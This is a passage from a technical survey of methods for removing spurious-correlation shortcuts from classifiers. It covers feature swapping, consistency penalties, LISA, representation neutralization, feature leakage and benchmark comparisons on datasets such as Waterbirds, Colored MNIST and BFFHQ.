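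Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't achieve this on same-label swaps. Suppose a network gives a waterbird a 95% probability of being a waterbird on water and 40% on land. The error on land adds little to the average loss, because only 5% of waterbirds appear there, and relying on the background helps with all the others. The penalty compares the two predictions for the same bird and increases with the gap between them, which here is 55 percentage points. If the penalty is strong enough, the network gets the lowest total loss by ignoring the background, even though the background still predicts the label in the training data.

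However, the penalty works only on pairs whose backgrounds differ. With same-label donors, the backgrounds differ in about 10% of pairs for either kind of bird. With any-label donors, they differ in 72% of pairs for waterbirds and 28% for landbirds, and with attribute-changing donors they differ in every pair. If no waterbird appeared on land, a waterbird and its same-label swap would always both show water, and the model could not learn from those pairs what to predict for a waterbird on land.

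#### Evidence from image classifiers

An early paper, *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017), used real photographs as the pairs. It grouped images that had the same class and showed the same object or person, and penalised the variance of the predictions within each group. Only a small fraction of the images needed this identity information. In one example, a network detected glasses in photographs of faces, and the training pictures of people with glasses had lower image quality. The network's error rate was about 2% on pictures with the same link between glasses and quality, but 65% when the researchers reversed the link.

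*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) generates the pairs instead. It trains CycleGAN, a generative model that translates pictures from one set into the style of another, to move an image between the subgroups of its class, such as from waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land. This is an attribute-changing rule in image space. The main part of the penalty averages the predictions for an image's generated versions, one per subgroup, and measures how far each prediction is from that average. If two versions get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, this part is about 0.10, and if they agree it is zero.

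The paper also explains why comparing versions of one image is stricter than an older approach, which only requires the predictions within a class to have the same distribution in every subgroup. Suppose half of the waterbirds on water get a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. If moving them all to land swapped the two halves' probabilities, the distribution would stay the same even though every bird's prediction had changed. A penalty on matched versions rules out this change, which the older requirement allows. Goel and colleagues prove that if predictions don't depend on the subgroup for matched versions, they don't depend on it within each class either.

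They tested how much the matching matters in an ablation on Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three kinds of pairs at three penalty strengths.

| Pairs | Strength 20 | Strength 50 | Strength 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different real birds of the same class, one on land and one on water | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| A bird and standard edits of it, such as rotations and flips | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
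| A bird and its CycleGAN translations | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Pairing different birds did poorly at every penalty strength, because the penalty discourages the network from responding to differences in both bird and background. Only the translated pairs improved at the strongest penalty. The standard edits can distort features that define the class, and a strong penalty makes the network ignore those features too. A latent swap keeps *r* fixed by construction, so it should behave like the translated pairs if separation is good, and more like the different-bird pairs and standard edits if it is not.

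In the main comparison, the full method reached 89.1% on the worst group, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training and 83.8% for GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed to minimise the loss of the worst-performing group. The full method combines the penalty with a variant of GroupDRO's objective, so its gain over ordinary training does not come from the penalty alone.

Goel and colleagues also tested a case in which one class had no bias-conflicting samples. In a set of skin images, about half of the benign lesions had a coloured bandage beside them and no malignant lesion did, so they could generate pairs only for the benign class. Even so, accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% with ordinary training to 78.9%. Penalising the use of bandages in one class evidently reduced the network's reliance on them in general. The derivation does not guarantee this, because the result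 depends on how the network generalises to combinations absent from its training data.

#### When the penalty adds nothing

*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), a study of models that generate sound and video together, compared a consistency penalty with adding labelled counterfactual examples to the training data. When every sample had a label, the two methods' scores were statistically indistinguishable (0.0011 and 0.0012, where lower is better). This fits the derivation. If the added examples already break the correlation, the cue no longer helps, and there is little reliance on it left for a penalty to reduce. Same-label swaps leave the correlation in place, so there is more reliance to reduce.

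The penalty does not need labels, so it can also use unlabelled video. It has to apply to the model's predictions, because a version that only made the internal representations similar scored 0.0140, more than ten times as high as the version applied to predictions.

### Continuous and multiple labels

"Same label" has an obvious meaning for two kinds of bird but not for sentiment scores from −3 to 3, where few clips have exactly the same score. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest cutting a continuous range into bins and treating each bin as a class. The width of the bins then determines what the swap removes. With two bins, positive and negative, a clip with a score of +0.2 could be the donor for a clip with +3. That would remove any link between the wall and the strength of a positive feeling, but keep the link between the wall and the sign. With seven bins, more of the correlation would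 remain, and a batch of 32 clips would have fewer than five per bin on average, so some clips might have no donor.

A smoother option is to make donors with similar scores more likely. *C-Mixup* (2022) does this for mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training samples and their labels. For a swap, each possible donor could have the weight

exp(−(*y* − *y′*)² / (2*h*²))

where *y* and *y′* are the scores of the recipient and donor, and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls as the scores move apart. A very small *h* gives a same-label swap and a very large one gives an any-label swap. In the batch of four, clip A has a score of +2.0 and its possible donors have scores of −1.5, +1.0 and −2.0. With *h* = 1, A would get its wall from C, the other positive clip, 99.6% of the time. With *h* = 3, that would fall to 51%, and A would get the wall of a negative clip almost half the time.

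A sample can also have several labels, such as one for each object in a photograph. Ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations, so a batch, or even the whole dataset, may contain no donor that matches on all ten. Matching on one label is easier, but *b* then remains as predictive of that label as before, and still predicts any other label correlated with it. Yao and colleagues name object detection and generative modelling as tasks where samples with the same label are hard to find.

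### Blending instead of swapping

Two methods from 2021 and 2022 choose partners by label but average the two samples instead of exchanging one component. They blend everything, so they don't need to separate *r* from *b*.

#### Representation Neutralization for Fairness

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, wanted to reduce a classifier's reliance on sensitive attributes such as gender. They trained a network normally, froze its encoder, and retrained only the classification head. The head's input was the average of the representations of two examples with the same label but different sensitive attributes. The target was the average of the original network's predictions for the two examples, softened to make them less confident.

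Unlike swapping, averaging makes the attribute constant. If the representation codes one group as +1 and the other as −1, every average is 0, so the head cannot use the attribute to fit the training data. But the head is also never trained on the values +1 and −1 that it will receive in use, and training on the averages does not determine how it responds to them. A second loss helps by blending each pair in uneven proportions, from 60:40 to 90:10, and penalising the head if its prediction differs from the one for the even blend. On the same scale, those blends have attribute values from 0.2 to 0.8, so this loss works as a consistency penalty on the attribute.

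When the attributes are unknown, Du and colleagues estimate them with a second network trained with GCE, like the bias branch of the image method. Within each class, they split the samples into two groups by this biased network's confidence.

The paper tests the method on income records, medical records and photographs of faces. On the medical data, the task was to predict high use of health services, and the sensitive attribute was whether a person was white. The gap in the table is the sum of the differences between the two groups in true positive and false positive rates, so 0 is ideal.

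| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2% | −0.210 |
| Blending, attributes estimated with GCE | 83.9% | −0.099 |
| Blending, attributes estimated with cross-entropy | 84.2% | −0.128 |
| Blending, random attributes | 85.6% | −0.163 |

Blending with estimated attributes halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Using the true attributes improved the fairness measures by a further 10% on average across the datasets. On the income data, the researchers also compared the direction in the representation that indicated "male" with the direction that led to a high-income prediction. The cosine similarity between the two directions fell from 0.272 to 0.075, although the frozen encoder still contained the same information about gender.

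The improvement with random attributes needs explaining, because random attributes reduce the rule to plain same-label blending, which does not weaken a cue. On the Waterbirds counts, 90% of landbird blends would contain two land backgrounds, compared with 0.3% of waterbird blends, so the blended background would be an even stronger cue. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pairs that happened to have different attributes. The consistency loss can act on exactly those pairs, so it is a likely cause, and the softened targets may also have contributed.

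#### LISA

Yao and colleagues' method, LISA, blends two kinds of pairs of training examples. Pairs of the first kind have the same label but different domains (their term for values of the spurious attribute). Pairs of the second kind have the same domain but different labels, and LISA blends the labels in the same proportion as the inputs. If a waterbird and a landbird are both on land, the background of the blend gives no clue to the proportions, so the network has to rely on the birds. Both kinds of pairs require attribute labels.

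LISA draws the blending proportion at random from a distribution symmetric around one half. Same-label blends of a land scene and a water scene therefore have the same distribution of backgrounds for both kinds of bird, whatever the original counts. This softens the attribute-changing rule but keeps its weakness, since the land scenes for waterbirds still come from 56 images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets. In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious cue is which demographic group a comment mentions. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight in training.

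| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Blending random pairs | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Upweighting | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting and blending within groups | 87.1% | 87.8% | 69.3% |
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 87.2% | 70.0% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

LISA's large gains over ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA come mostly from balancing the groups. It draws a batch from each group at every step, which by itself gives the rare groups equal influence. On Waterbirds it beat plain upweighting by only 1.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. On CelebA it beat upweighting by 6 points, but upweighting with blending inside each group came within 1.5 points of LISA.

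CivilComments gives the clearest evidence that the choice of partner matters. LISA used only same-label pairs from different domains there, and it beat within-group blending with upweighting by 3.3 points. CivilComments is also the closest of the three to feature swapping, because LISA blended a language model's vectors for the comments instead of the comments themselves. When the researchers balanced the groups in Waterbirds beforehand, LISA scored 87.1% and ordinary training 88.1%, so LISA's benefit depends on having a correlation to remove.

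Yao and colleagues also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ordinary training or random blending when the classifier is linear, the data have bell-shaped distributions and the spurious correlation is strong enough. The guarantee includes an error term that grows with the ratio of input features to samples in a bias-conflicting group. Their Waterbirds network, ResNet-50, passes 2,048 features to its final layer, so with 56 waterbirds on land the ratio would be about 37. The theorem is therefore informative only when there are many bias-conflicting samples.

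More recent results confirm how much accuracy depends on the bias-conflicting samples. In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer tested a later method that retrains only the end of the network, as Du and colleagues' method does, but uses real data with balanced groups instead of blends. It reached 90.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the full training set, and 15.1% when they removed all the bias-conflicting samples.

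## What a swap cannot remove

The calculations for the three donor rules assumed perfect separation, which trained encoders do not achieve. Leakage means that the robust component *r* holds some spurious information, or that the spurious component *b* holds some robust information. A swap cannot remove spurious information from *r*, and it can lower accuracy when *b* holds robust information.

### Leakage in each direction

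Suppose a yellow wall casts a faint tint on the speaker's face, and the encoder for *r* picks up the tint along with the smile. A swap gives the clip a different wall but doesn't change *r*, so the tint stays. If the tint matches the wall's original colour in 80% of the clips, a rule that uses only the tint labels 77% of them correctly (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2). This accuracy is the same whichever donor is used, because swaps don't change the relationship between *y* and *r*.

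Any-label swaps might even increase the network's reliance on the tint. They make the wall information in *b* useless, so the robust head can get the wall's colour only from *r*. In Lee and colleagues' method, only the sample weights counteract this, by emphasising clips whose wall colour does not match the label.

Now suppose that *r* holds the speaker's mouth, while the eyes have leaked into *b*. One clip shows a mouth that is four times as common in positive clips as in negative ones, and eyes that are nine times as common. If the labels are balanced and the two clues are independent within each class, the odds of a positive label are 36 to 1, a probability of 97%. An any-label swap replaces the eyes with those of a random clip, so the best classifier for the swapped data ignores the eyes and gives a positive label a probability of only 80%. A same-label swap takes the eyes from another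 positive clip, so they still indicate the label and the classifier can still reach 97%.

| Information | Link with the label after an any-label swap | Link with the label after a same-label swap |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, held in *b* | Removed | Kept |
| Robust, leaked into *b* | Removed | Kept |
| Spurious, leaked into *r* | Kept | Kept |

Any-label swaps therefore remove the shortcut in *b* along with any robust information there, while same-label swaps preserve both.

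### A linear model of incomplete edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) works out the harm done by a similar problem in counterfactual texts, which people wrote by changing a few words of an example so that its label changed. Those edits alter robust features and flip the label, whereas a swap alters spurious features and keeps the label.

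In Joshi and He's model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust and spurious features follow bell-shaped distributions with unit variance, centred on *y*μᵣ and *y*μₛ, where μᵣ and μₛ are fixed vectors of length 1. A linear regression trained on these data gives the two kinds of feature weights of equal size, μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3. The ideal predictor gives the robust features a weight of μᵣ/2 and ignores the spurious ones. Joshi and He define a predictor's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and the ideal ones, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Ordinary training gives an error of 1/6, or about 0.167.

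If editors move all the robust features to the centre of the opposite class, the regression learns the ideal predictor, because the spurious features now appear equally often with both labels and don't help predict them. If editors change only some of the robust features, the regression does not use the unedited ones either, for the same reason.

Let *a* be the edited share of the robust signal, measured by squared length. Joshi and He conclude that edited data do more harm than good when *a* is below about 0.767. Their calculation omits the covariance between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. Including it gives an error of (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)) and lowers the threshold to 1/2. This still supports their main conclusion that editing too few of the robust features is worse than adding no edited data.

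The result carries over to any-label swaps in a different form. Robust signal that leaks into *b* loses its link with the label, as an unedited robust feature does in the original model, so the same formula applies, with *a* as the share that stays in *r*. If a share *q* of the spurious signal leaks into *r*, that share keeps its link with the label, and the error is *q* / (2(2 + *q*)). The table gives the error for a regression trained only on swapped data, with leakage in one direction at a time.

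| Share that leaks | Spurious signal leaks into *r* | Robust signal leaks into *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 100% | 0.167 | 0.500 |

Spurious signal in *r* can at worst cancel the benefit of swapping. Robust signal in *b* can do more harm, because any-label swaps become worse than ordinary training once more than half of the robust signal leaks into *b*. Same-label swaps leave the error at 0.167 no matter how much leaks, because the features in this model are already independent within each class.

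Joshi and He found a similar pattern in real text. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a language model, RoBERTa, on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions in which people had only inserted words. Its accuracy on further insertions was 79.3%, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of unedited examples. But on examples where the edit changed a negation, its accuracy was only 55.0%, compared with 69.3% for the other model. The negation test had just 80 examples, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

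### How well trained networks separate features

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark from February 2026, measured leakage directly on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. For the X-rays, the label was pleural effusion and the spurious cue was the patient's sex. In each training set, 95% of the images followed the correlation between label and cue.

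The network turned each image into four numbers, two for predicting the label and two for predicting the cue. It was given the correct cue for every training image, which feature-swapping methods usually don't have. The benchmark compared several ways to separate the two parts better, but it did not test swapping. One is rebalancing, which repeats the rare combinations of label and cue. Other methods penalise statistical dependence between the two parts, measured for example by distance correlation or mutual information (how much one part reveals about the other).

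To measure leakage, the researchers tried to predict the cue from the label's part and the label from the cue's part, using the majority answer among each test image's 30 nearest neighbours. The cue and label were unrelated in these test images, so 50% accuracy means no leakage. On a test set with the correlation reversed, they also measured AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. The table gives the results for X-rays.

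| Method | Sex predicted from the disease part | Disease predicted from the sex part | AUROC, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 63% | 46% |
| Rebalancing | 67% | 57% | 84% |
| Distance correlation | 76% | 56% | 49% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 54% | 54% | 85% |
| Mutual information | 52% | 50% | 85% |

With ordinary training, much more spurious information leaked into the label's part than robust information into the cue's part. The digits (80% against 52%) and the retinal scans (84% against 61%) showed the same imbalance. This is a problem for swapping, which cannot remove spurious information from *r*.

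The last two rows show that networks can achieve nearly complete separation, at least with cue labels and only two numbers per part. The mutual-information method took 52 minutes on the X-rays and 501 on the digits, compared with 6 and 1 for ordinary training. Distance correlation with rebalancing took 3 minutes on each.

Distance correlation did little on its own, probably because its penalty conflicted with the task. Disease and sex went together in 95% of the training images, so two parts that each predicted their own target correctly would have been strongly dependent, which the penalty discouraged. Rebalancing removes the conflict. But the mutual-information method worked without rebalancing, so the conflict cannot be the whole explanation.

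A model can also predict well when the cue has leaked into the label's part of the latent space. On the digits, rebalancing raised the AUROC under reversal from 88% to 97%, yet the cue was still 84% predictable from the label's part. The network still encoded the cue there but mostly no longer used it to predict the label.

Lee and colleagues checked their own method's separation by replacing each test image's spurious component, *b*, with another image's. On coloured digits, the robust head's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.4%, so it still relied partly on *b*. On faces, its accuracy at predicting age barely changed (57.4% before and 58.4% after), which they take as a sign of good separation. But the bias head's accuracy at predicting gender was no better than guessing, at 49.0% before the swap and 51.6% after. If *b* carried little usable information about gender, replacing it was a weak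 test of separation. The check also cannot detect gender information in *r*, because the swap leaves *r* unchanged.

### Why separation needs an assumption

In the linear model of Joshi and He, the robust and spurious features play identical roles in the training data, so exchanging their names would leave the data unchanged. A method therefore needs information beyond the inputs and labels to tell which features are spurious.

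One option is to label the spurious attribute, as the medical benchmark did. Another is to collect data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and look for features whose relationship with the label stays the same in all of them. Lee et al. and Sun et al. instead assume that the network learns the spurious cue first, and their bias losses amplify whatever it learns first.

This assumption is less safe for weaker correlations. In the simplified model from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, the cue needs to be only slightly stronger than the robust feature for the network to learn it first when 95% of samples are bias-aligned, but 2.5 times as strong when 70% are. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern with textures added to images. Networks relied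 heavily on textures that were highly predictive early in training, and less on equally visible textures that were less predictive. Later fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut quickly restored the reliance. A network trained with swaps might lose its robustness in the same way.

#### Cues that are not much easier

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) tested what happens when the cue is only somewhat easier than the robust feature. It used artificial data built from inputs of +1 and −1, which let the researchers control the complexity of both features. In one version, the cue was the product of four inputs and the robust feature was the product of ten. The network learned the cue long before the robust feature, and two existing debiasing methods successfully used an early version of the network to find the bias-conflicting samples.

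Another version used staircase functions, which combine simple terms with progressively more complex ones. The network learned the cue and the robust feature at the same time, and both debiasing methods performed poorly. Qiu and colleagues scored each method by dividing the number of true exceptions it selected by the number of samples that were selected, true exceptions, or both. For example, a method that selects 50 clips, including 30 of the 50 true exceptions, scores 30/70, or 0.43. No score reached 0.5 on the staircase data or on a harder image dataset, and giving the selected samples more weight did not improve worst-group accuracy.

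Neither method swaps features, but a swap's bias branch depends on the same order of learning. Qiu and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks have unusually easy cues, so good results on coloured digits may not carry over to subtler biases. Yet even cues almost as complex as the robust feature made models learn that feature considerably more slowly.

More encouragingly, they also found that networks stored the cue and the robust feature in largely separate groups of neurons, even with ordinary training. The two may therefore be separable even when the order of learning does not show which is spurious.

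#### Cues that are harder than the label

If the cue is harder to learn than the robust feature, the bias component could encode the robust feature and the robust component could encode the cue. Suppose most expressions are obvious and the cue is a faint watermark. The bias branch learns the expressions first, so *b* encodes the face. Clips with ambiguous expressions then get the highest weights, and the robust branch learns the watermark because it is the best remaining evidence for their labels.

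An any-label swap would make this worse. It would combine each clip's watermark with a random clip's face and train the robust head to predict the label that goes with the watermark, so the head would learn to ignore faces. This is a prediction based on how the swap works, not an experimental result. Marty and colleagues did find that networks with enough data came to rely on watermarks of this kind more than on the digits.

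### Cues shared across modalities

Suppose a channel films its favourable reviews in a studio with a yellow wall, a jingle and a host who always opens with the same phrase. Each cue identifies the studio. If a swap replaces only the video's spurious component, the jingle and the phrase still predict the label, so a shortcut based on them remains just as accurate.

*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025) represents such cases with a single unobserved variable that covers frequent words, speaker identity, topics and background colours. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) measures correlations in both text and images by lift, which is how often a word or object appears with a label compared with what chance would predict. It trains a separate debiasing model for each modality.

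Sun and colleagues swap spurious components in all three modalities. If these components are perfectly separated from the rest, swapping removes every cue's link with the label, whether they come from one donor or three. Using one donor would give more realistic combinations, because the wall, jingle and phrase would stay together. Using three would add variety but could pair one studio's wall with another's jingle.

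Leakage in one modality is enough to keep the shortcut available. If the text encoder puts the host's phrase in its robust component, the model can still use the phrase after the wall and the jingle are swapped. Sun and colleagues did not test swaps in a single modality, but they left one modality at a time out of the bias estimate that sets the sample weights. Accuracy on a test set designed to remove that modality's correlations fell by 0.35 to 2.54 points, so the estimate from the other two modalities missed some of the omitted modality's bias.

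Some useful information exists only in the combination of modalities. Sarcasm, for instance, may show as cheerful words in a flat voice. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026), a survey of multimodal learning, describes models that detected sarcasm partly from canned laughter. It notes that shortcuts and real interactions between modalities both increase the mutual information between a representation and the label, so training that only maximises mutual information cannot distinguish them. If the flat voice ends up in *b*, a swap could replace it with a donor's cheerful voice. The new example would then pair cheerful words with a cheerful voice but keep the recipient's negative label, which would be wrong.

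### Recombined vectors and true counterfactuals

A true counterfactual shows what a particular clip would have been like if one factor had been different. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

1. Recover the factors that produced the example.
2. Change one of them.
3. Generate the example again from the changed set.

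A feature swap approximates the first step with its encoders and carries out the second by replacing *b*. It then joins the two vectors without computing how the change would have affected anything else.

Reddy and colleagues use a causal model in which outside influences affect both the robust and the spurious factors, but these factors do not affect each other. They measure confounding as twice the mutual information between two factors, and prove that this measure falls to zero when either factor is set independently of the outside influences. An any-label swap sets the spurious factor independently if separation is perfect. For the 1,000 clips, it would lower the measure from 1.43 bits to 0, or to 0.30 if the swapped clips were mixed equally with the originals. Same-label swaps would leave it at 1.43 because expression and label always match in this example.

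The theory also requires a one-to-one match between the learned factors and the true ones, which swap training does not guarantee. Results can vary widely even between methods meant to make the same intervention. Reddy and colleagues used four kinds of image generator to change the robust factor in coloured digits. Test accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 80.3%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training.

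Their model does not cover cases where the robust factor affects the spurious one. For example, an excited speaker may wave their hands and blur the picture. If *b* encodes the blur, a swap could combine the excited face with a still scene. A true counterfactual with a different wall would keep the blur, because the speaker would still be waving.

Context can also rule out some combinations. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* gives an example in which a model judges whether product reviews are helpful, and the reviewer's opinion of the product is a spurious feature. Ninety percent of the reviewers are straightforward and write positively about products they like and negatively about those they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic and write neutrally about products they like and positively about those they dislike.

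If half of the reviewers like the product, a positive review has a 90% chance of coming from a straightforward reviewer who likes it. An editor who assumes this most likely context would write only a negative version. But the reviewer might be sarcastic, in which case the counterfactual would be neutral. The paper proves that guessing the most likely context can never make a model ignore more than true counterfactuals do, and in general makes it ignore less. In this example, the model could still respond to a neutral tone.

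A random swap avoids this mistake because it copies tones from real reviews, 5% of which are neutral. But if sarcastic wording is in *r* and tone is in *b*, an any-label swap would give about 45% of the sarcastic reviews a negative tone, which no sarcastic reviewer in the example uses. These pairs do little harm if wording alone determines the label, since the network should ignore tone anyway. If the label depends on wording and tone together, the recipient's label may be wrong for the new pair.

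## Experiments with planted biases

Researchers can measure how well a method removes a shortcut if they plant it themselves. They choose the cue, decide how often it accompanies the label, and build a test set where the cue carries no information about the label. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) describes the usual procedure for digits. Each digit gets its own colour with probability ρ, and otherwise one of the other nine colours at random. The training set uses a large ρ, and the test set uses ρ = 0.1, which makes all ten colours equally common for every digit.

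If ρ is 0.99 in training, a network that uses only colour will score 99% on similar data and 10% on the test set, while one that uses only shape will score about the same on both. The test score is therefore a rough measure of how much the network still depends on colour, although ordinary mistakes about shapes also lower it.

### The three datasets

Lee and colleagues used two datasets with artificial cues and one made of unaltered photographs. Colored MNIST has 55,000 training images, with the colour on the digit, not the background. At the 1% setting, 491 of the images are bias-conflicting. Corrupted CIFAR-10 has about 45,000 training images, and its ten distortions are applied at the highest of five severities. At the 1% setting, 442 of its images are bias-conflicting.

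The bias in Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ) was planted by choosing 19,200 photographs, all but 96 of which show either a woman aged 10 to 29 or a man aged 40 to 59.

The BFFHQ test set, unlike the other two, contains only bias-conflicting faces. A network that judged age purely by gender would score 0% on it, and random guessing would score 50%.

### Accuracy in the original experiments

The table compares swapping with ordinary training and with Learning from Failure, the method from Nam and colleagues that supplied the sample weights. Each number is an average over three runs.

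| Dataset | Bias-conflicting share | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 65.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 84.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 89.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
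| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 41.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

Swapping did best in every row, leading Learning from Failure by 9 to 20 points on the digits but by at most 3.4 points on the photographs. The lead on BFFHQ is about 17 faces per 1,000, and the lead on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 5% is smaller than the variation between runs.

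For Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1%, the 36.5% in the table is more plausible than the 52.3% in the paper's ablation. Lee and colleagues also tested two versions of the dataset with other distortions. At 1%, swapping reached 44.4% and 43.6% on these versions, compared with 41.5% and 42.3% for Learning from Failure. Those leads of 1 to 3 points are consistent with 36.5%, whereas 52.3% would mean a lead of 19 points.

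In the ablation, accuracy on the digits rose from 52.1% with ordinary training to 74.0% with the two weighted branches and no swap. Adding the delayed swap raised it by only about 8 more points, out of a total gain of about 30. On the photographs, the two branches without the swap did worse than Learning from Failure (27.7% against 33.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 59.4% against 62.2% on BFFHQ), so much of the swap's gain there only made up for that deficit.

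Knowing the type of cue in advance can help more than swapping. ReBias, an earlier method that assumes the cue is a local pattern such as colour or texture, reached 87.4% on the digits at 1%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it roughly matched ordinary training at 1% (25.7% against 25.8%) and beat it at 5% (43.4% against 39.4%), but swapping did better at both.

### Variety and repetition

Lee and colleagues argued for swapping because they had found that varied bias-conflicting samples help more than repeated ones. When half of each batch came from a pool of 491 bias-conflicting digits, accuracy was 67.2%, and with a larger pool of 2,449 it was 83.8%. Swapping reached 81.7% with only the smaller pool, so on the digits it provided nearly all the benefit of the extra variety. It fell further short on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where swapping reached 36.5% and the larger pool reached 47.0%.

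More recent results suggest that repetition can work much better than it did in this experiment. In *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) resampled the training images so that every colour was equally common for each digit. This method reached 84.4% on the digits and 50.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10, again with 1% bias-conflicting images.

The proportion of bias-conflicting images may explain much of the difference. With ten equally common colours, these images make up 90% of each batch. In Lee and colleagues' half-and-half batches, each digit still had its own colour half the time and each other colour only about 6% of the time, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.44 instead of 0. Their 67.2% may reflect this remaining correlation as well as memorisation. The two studies also used different optimisers and regularisation, so the comparison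 is only suggestive. Unlike swapping, resampling requires the value of the cue for every training image.

### Evidence that the components separated

When Lee and colleagues replaced each test image's spurious component with that of a donor image, the robust head lost only about 5 points of accuracy on the digits. The bias head predicted the donor's colour correctly for 94.3% of images, compared with 98.1% accuracy before the replacement. These results are fairly convincing evidence that the model separates spurious features from robust ones on the digits.

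The face results are harder to interpret. The bias head's accuracy on gender was close to 50% both before and after the replacement. This looks like guessing, but the interpretation depends on the test set, which the paper does not name for this check. The paper probably used its usual bias-conflicting set, because the robust head scored only 57.4% on age. A balanced set would have included many easy bias-aligned faces and raised that score to around 75% or higher.

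In a bias-conflicting set, age and gender always point to opposite answers. A bias head that used only gender would score near 100%, and one that used only age would score near 0%. A score near 50% could therefore mean the head used both about equally, which is more likely than guessing because the head had trained on 19,104 bias-aligned faces.

The spurious component probably contained age as well as gender, because the bias head's accuracy stayed near 50% after the replacement. If the head had taken age from the robust component, its accuracy would have risen to about 75%, since about half of the donors would have had a gender that agreed with the recipient's age.

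The robust head's accuracy rose by only one point after the replacement, so the head made little use of gender information from the spurious component. But it still misclassified the age of about 42% of the faces. If it classifies age well on bias-aligned faces, as later reruns suggest, most of those errors probably come from gender information in the robust component, which swapping spurious components cannot remove.

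### A version for graphs

In *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted the swap to graphs, which are sets of points joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Their method is called DisC. They converted images of digits into graphs of up to 75 small patches and planted a correlation between the digit and the background colour.

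DisC first uses a small network to score how likely each edge is to belong to the digit rather than the background. These scores split the graph into two weighted versions, one for each encoder. The losses and the any-label swap closely follow the image method.

When 90% of the training images had their digit's usual background, a standard graph network scored 29.0% on unbiased test graphs, Lee and colleagues' method with graph encoders scored 56.7%, and DisC scored 78.1%. DisC scored almost as well (77.7%) with background colours it had never seen, so it had not just learned to ignore a fixed list of colours. It helped much less on images of clothing with a weaker 80% bias, raising accuracy from 63.6% to 66.9%.

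Fan and colleagues also ran both methods without the swap. The swap improved DisC further, but it seldom improved Lee and colleagues' method on graphs and sometimes made it worse. Fan and colleagues attribute this to poor separation without the edge scores, which fits the effects of leakage described earlier.

### Later comparisons

Newer methods have outperformed swapping on all three datasets. Asaad and colleagues' method, GERNE, computes the training update on two batches with different amounts of bias, then extrapolates beyond the update from the less biased batch. The table compares GERNE with swapping when neither method receives labels for the cue. Asaad and colleagues took the swapping results from earlier work rather than rerunning the method.

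| Dataset and bias-conflicting share | Swapping | GERNE |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 65.2% | 77.3% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 36.5% | 45.6% |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |

#### Choosing when to stop

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) reran swapping in *BiasEdit* as a baseline for an image-editing method. They found that swapping's success can depend on which saved version of the network, or checkpoint, the researcher keeps. They say that earlier studies, including Lee and colleagues', chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on bias-conflicting test images. A developer who does not know the cue has no such test set, so Seo and colleagues also chose checkpoints using validation images with the same bias as the training data.

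The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting images under both rules.

| Dataset and bias-conflicting share | Ordinary training, chosen on validation data | Swapping, chosen on validation data | Ordinary training, chosen on test data | Swapping, chosen on test data |
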